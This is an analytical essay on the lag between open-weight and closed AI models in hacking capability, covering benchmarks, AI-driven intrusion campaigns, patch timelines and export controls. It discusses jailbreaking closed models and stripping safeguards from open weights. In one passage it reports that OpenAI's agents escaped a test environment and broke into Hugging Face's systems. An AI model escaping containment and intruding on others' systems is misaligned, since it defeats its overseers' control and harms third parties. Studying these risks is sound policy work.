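The most capable models in AISI's hacking evaluations, which began in 2023, have consistently been closed. Their lead is less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them. On CyberGym, which mainly counts crashes, Z.ai reported 84.5% for its GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the two models were level.

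On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Z.ai also ran a timed test of exploit writing, in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks in the extra time and Mythos 5 completed 66 more. Nobody outside Z.ai had verified these scores when CNA reported them, but a company has little reason to invent results in which its own product loses.

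Open-weight models trail closed models by more in writing exploits than in finding flaws, which slightly favors defenders. A defender mainly has to find a flaw to repair it, while an attacker also needs a working exploit.

In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jumps as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By September, GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known browser flaws in Anthropic's tests. That skill therefore spread to an open-weight model in four to five months.

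*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the long, multi-step attack scenarios in the company's suite. The model often finished the early stages but failed to carry its progress through the rest. Irregular judged it roughly comparable in overall hacking skill to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, though less reliable.

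### Capability lag and access lag

The lags that CAISI and AISI publish measure capability. CAISI tested the American models without their system-level safeguards and included the restricted Mythos Preview. Its results therefore show how soon a downloadable model can match closed models that run without those safeguards, which ordinary customers never get to use.

Access lag is the time between when a person can first use a skill through a closed model and when they can first use it through an open-weight one, so it differs from person to person. The table shows this lag for exploit writing at the level of Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 matched in Anthropic's test.

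| Person | First access to this level | Head start before GLM-5.3's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a security team that Anthropic selected | April 2026, through Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Someone who can defeat the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 at the earliest | Up to about 2.5 months |
| Someone whose requests every closed model blocks | Late August 2026, through GLM-5.3 | None |

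CNA describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anyone who found a reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 would therefore have had a model stronger than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. In AISI's argument, only the selected security team gets time to prepare, and a successful jailbreak would shorten that time.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark with it.

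A customer who accepts those refusals gets little or no help from Opus 4.7 with the kind of hacking the benchmark tests. GLM-5.2 is more useful to that person, even though it is less capable. Because of the refusals, SaferAI's hacking comparison presumably relies more on GPT-5.5 than on Opus 4.7.

SaferAI's result depends on how the testers worded their requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. Opus 4.7 also does not represent all closed models. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker can pick the closed model with the weakest safeguards, at least until its developer fixes them.

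Restrictions on closed models also hinder some defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their guardrails blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used the model to contain the attack.

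The preparation-time argument depends on organizations like Hugging Face being able to defend themselves, and a closed model's safeguards stopped Hugging Face from doing so. This is a single case, and registration schemes could prevent others like it, but defenders who first get a skill from an open-weight model get it on the same day as attackers.

### How easily users remove safeguards

Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes little skill or money. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, so most users can download a version that someone else has modified.

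In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards on biochemical and hacking tasks. Removing the safeguards raised dangerous capabilities substantially. The difference grew with model size, because small models cannot do much harm even when they comply with harmful requests.

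Evaluators hardly needed such methods with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rarely refused a hacking task in their tests.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. CNA lists three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Only the training carries over when people run the weights themselves, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people use or modify the model after release, Axios reported.

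### Who can run the largest models

The strongest open-weight models are too big for ordinary computers, which slows their spread somewhat. GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, so an 8-bit copy takes up about 750 gigabytes. An H100 data-center chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least ten, and more to leave room for the text the model is working on. At the price in the Princeton-led study of cheap tuning, less than $4.50 an hour for each chip, ten would cost less than $45 an hour to rent. A criminal group or an intelligence service can easily afford that, and so can many individuals for a few hours.

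A user can also pay a hosting company for access to its copy of the model. This costs much less but allows some oversight, because the host can watch for abuse and close accounts. Avoiding oversight entirely requires running the model on rented or owned hardware.

Smaller models lower the barrier further because they need less hardware. Z.ai has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, whose 320 billion parameters would fill about 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each, still more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Models of around 32 billion parameters fit on a single good card, and OpenAI built its larger gpt-oss model to fit on one H100.

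The best evidence on how far models that run on one machine trail closed models comes from 2025. In the Cyber-Zero tests, even a tuned Qwen3-32B scored slightly below a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released six months earlier, so the lag was probably at least six months. The larger gpt-oss model did better, passing Claude Opus 4 on Cybench within 75 days of Opus 4's release, though not on CVE-Bench. No published test from 2026 seems to measure this lag on CTF challenges.

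A small machine can run a large model by loading it from disk piece by piece, but only slowly, and speed matters more in an attack than in a benchmark. The agents in one real intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would take far too long on such a machine.

### What attackers have used

That intrusion was part of a campaign that the security company CrowdStrike disclosed on 29 October 2026. A group linked to China, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 US organizations. The group ran ARTEX, an open-source agent scaffold for hacking, mainly on DeepSeek.

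CrowdStrike told reporters that the group had compromised about 140 of the targets. That figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in the evidence. It confirmed that the attackers had continued working inside the networks of nine organizations.

iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a person directed the agents throughout and that the group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. Press accounts don't make clear whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for a hosted copy. If it paid, the attack is better evidence of the risk from a cheap, weakly monitored service than of the risk from open weights.

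Price may affect the spread of hacking skill as much as openness does. If AISI's estimates for a cyber-range run apply, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The main gains were speed and reach. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500, The Vanguard USA reports. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 partway through October, though some of the rise may be because analysts had learned what to look for. Since late August, Google's threat analysts have seen several groups, including criminals who extort money, use ARTEX.

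Attackers had already been using AI tools for months. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, and the timing does not prove that AI caused the increase.

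Attackers also use closed models. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists Claude Code and ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code ran the commands. ARTEX can connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

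V4 Pro was only about as good as a closed model from November 2025 on AISI's narrow tasks, but some attackers found it good enough. The attacks of 2026 relied on skill that open-weight models already had, at a price that let one operator work on many targets at once. In the preparation-time argument, by contrast, the danger comes when models reach a new level of skill. CTF tests measure the hardest challenge a model can solve, but growth in attacks like those of 2026 depends more on cost and on scaffolds such as ARTEX.

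ARTEX also illustrates AISI's point that a release is irreversible. iTnews reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Copies of a model would likewise keep circulating if its developer took down the weights.

### Whether CTF skill predicts attacks

Some security researchers doubt that the recent attacks show much skill. Rohit Nambiar, who worked on Google's report on ARTEX, described the users as "unsophisticated" and found no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews. Google's Mandiant unit added that the attackers still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. CrowdStrike similarly found that AI had mostly sped up existing techniques in 2025, though attacks by groups using AI rose 89% that year, according to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build,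 Cybersecurity Firm Says*.

If most break-ins use a stolen password, a model's score on a cryptography challenge is a poor guide to the damage it can do. This is a strong objection to forecasting the number of attacks from CTF scores. It is a weaker objection to using the scores to estimate when attackers will gain a skill, since an attacker who can already scale up simple methods can also scale up harder ones once the model can perform them.

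*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm over open-weight models may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never ran its own code on ExploitBench. That evidence is now out of date, since GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in Anthropic's test.

Irregular's finding that GLM-5.2 could not complete a long attack is a better reason for doubt, but it applies to a model working alone. In the Vapor Panda campaign, a person set the goals and ARTEX's planner divided the work among agents. Both supply the long-range planning that open-weight models lack. A model that does well on short tasks but poorly on long ones may therefore be more useful to a human attacker than its range results suggest, and the four-to-five-month lag on narrow tasks may be more relevant in that case.

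### What defenders have done with open models

The best-known defensive success came from Tenzai, an Israeli security start-up that finished first on the third-quarter leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that pays people to find and report flaws. Tenzai said it had used GLM-5.2, according to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that participants searched the live networks of government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines over three months, and that the contest has also become a place to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

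Stronger closed models were on sale throughout the contest, so the result shows that a team can win with a model that trails by some months. It does not show that GLM-5.2 is better at hacking than those models, because the leaderboard ranks people by the reputation they earn from their reports. Tenzai's ranking also depended on its own software, its staff and the number of targets it could afford to examine.

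Z.ai cites such uses to argue that closed developers should not decide who gets strong defensive tools. It offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and Axios reports that Z.ai's models have found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used Apache and VMware products. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions more.

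Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. The Next Web quotes his view that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital cannot change its defenses in a week the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

The two men are talking about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can use a new model during an attack, and Tenzai sells that ability. Publishing the weights helps such organizations, and also small teams that no closed developer would vet. A hospital with an old network gains much less from a downloadable model but still faces attackers who have one.

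### Whether four to seven months is long enough

Preparation time helps only if defenders can finish their work within it. Somebody has to find each flaw and report it, the developer has to write and publish a fix, and every user has to install it. Security researchers commonly give a developer 90 days before they publish a flaw. If a defender found a flaw on the first day of a four-month lag and the developer took all 90 days, users would have about one month to install the fix. With a seven-month lag, they would have about four. If the defender found the flaw in the third month instead, the fix would come out after the four-month lag had ended.

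Z.ai claims to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). That averages about nine flaws to fix per project, four of them of medium to high severity. A project with paid staff could fix one of those four a month, but the average doesn't reflect the load on very large projects or on those that depend on one or two volunteers. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old, so decades of human review had missed them. Other models will probably find more.

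For these flaws, the lag between closed and open models may not show how long maintainers had to make fixes. If Z.ai can find a flaw with GLM-5.3, so can an attacker who has the weights. Unless someone with a closed model had reported the flaw earlier, maintainers had only the time between Z.ai's warning and the release of the weights, which came two weeks after the announcement.

ExploitBench gives each model the vulnerable code, a description and the patch, which is roughly what an attacker has after a fix is published and before a target installs it. As open-weight models get better at this test, users have less time to install updates safely. NTD reports that attackers already try to exploit the delay before updates are installed. Some attacks also begin before defenders know of a flaw, and CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) records a 42% rise in the exploitation of flaws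 before public disclosure.

No published study seems to compare measured patching times with the lag. Based on the steps above, four to seven months could be enough for a responsive developer to fix a flaw that defenders find early. It is probably too short for organizations that postpone updates, and equipment that no longer receives updates will stay unpatched however long the lag is. That is one reason AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security measures and AI-assisted defenses, many of which work even if nobody knows about the particular flaw.

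### What developers have changed

Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the four-month lag by about an eighth. The delay gave the company time to test GLM-5.3 with selected partners, strengthen its safeguards and warn organizations about flaws in their systems.

Other Chinese developers went further in the autumn. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models' hacking ability would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm." Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, so users cannot download or customize the full version. Qwen had been among the world's most downloaded families of open-weight models.

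These decisions differ in how well they last. Withholding the weights keeps control with the developer, as with any closed model. Leaving hacking material out of the training protects public weights better than refusals do, because users cannot switch on a skill the model never learned, although they can try to teach it. In the CTF-Dojo tests, training on a few hundred successful attempts added about 10 points to Qwen3-32B's score, and a model with strong general programming skills may learn hacking quickly. Nobody seems to have published such a test on Kimi K3.1 Pro or Hy4. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the approach balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot remove all the risk.

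American companies have mostly urged caution about models other than their own. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models near the state of the art in hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape," as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, but the warning agrees with what AISI, which sells nothing, had written in July.

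Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but that developers should test all powerful models for safety, open or not, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar but more detailed proposal, with several tiers of openness and a risk assessment to decide each model's tier. Under such a scheme, a developer might release a model's weights to everyone if it is weak at hacking, but only to vetted users if it is strong.

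### What governments have changed

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. They would ban the export of six and require licenses for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The ban would cover technologies such as AI that helps attack networks or generates malicious code, when the targets are sensitive systems such as critical infrastructure, defense and government. AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need a license, since defenders use it too. The list was still a draft in mid-November, but companies have had to register covered exports since the day of the announcement.

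The draft also covers large general models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures.

Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, but no model from DeepSeek or Z.ai does. GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking that CAISI had tested by September, has just over a third of the required parameters. It could still qualify by ranking in the top ten, but it would not have qualified on size or computing power.

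Developers could still publish weights under China's proposed export controls. The ministry promised automatic licenses for open-source releases and would exempt technology that is already public, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases within a week of the announcement. But an automatic license probably would not help with technology in the banned group. Much depends on whether officials treat a general model that can write exploits as banned attack technology or as an ordinary model with a useful side skill.

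The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models.

### Whether the lag may now widen by choice

If no open-weight model improved on GLM-5.3, the lag would grow by a month every month. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be level with closed models from about April 2026, so the lag would pass seven months by the end of November and reach a year by April 2027.

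Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have all held something back, and on Moonshot AI's own test the restrictions lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score. China's planned export curbs would also affect more models as models grow. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), far above the threshold of 2 trillion.

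But the lag depends on the best open-weight model, so it won't widen just because most developers hold back. DeepSeek, whose models attackers already favor, has continued to publish weights under the interim rules. The draft may speed up some releases, since companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rules take effect, as ChinaTalk points out. And Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on that test, so restrictions can slow progress in hacking without stopping it.

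Closed developers also affect the lag. Axios noted in August that some American companies were slowing their releases over security risks, which would shorten the capability lag if open-weight developers kept up their pace. When closed developers restrict their strongest models to vetted users, the capability lag stays the same, but the access lag for everyone else shrinks, sometimes to zero.

Restraint also cannot undo past releases. Anyone can keep GLM-5.3 and train it further, and Z.ai itself more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score with training alone. A wider lag would therefore delay the spread of skills that only newer closed models have, but anyone who can rent the hardware would still have access to the hacking skill of spring 2026.
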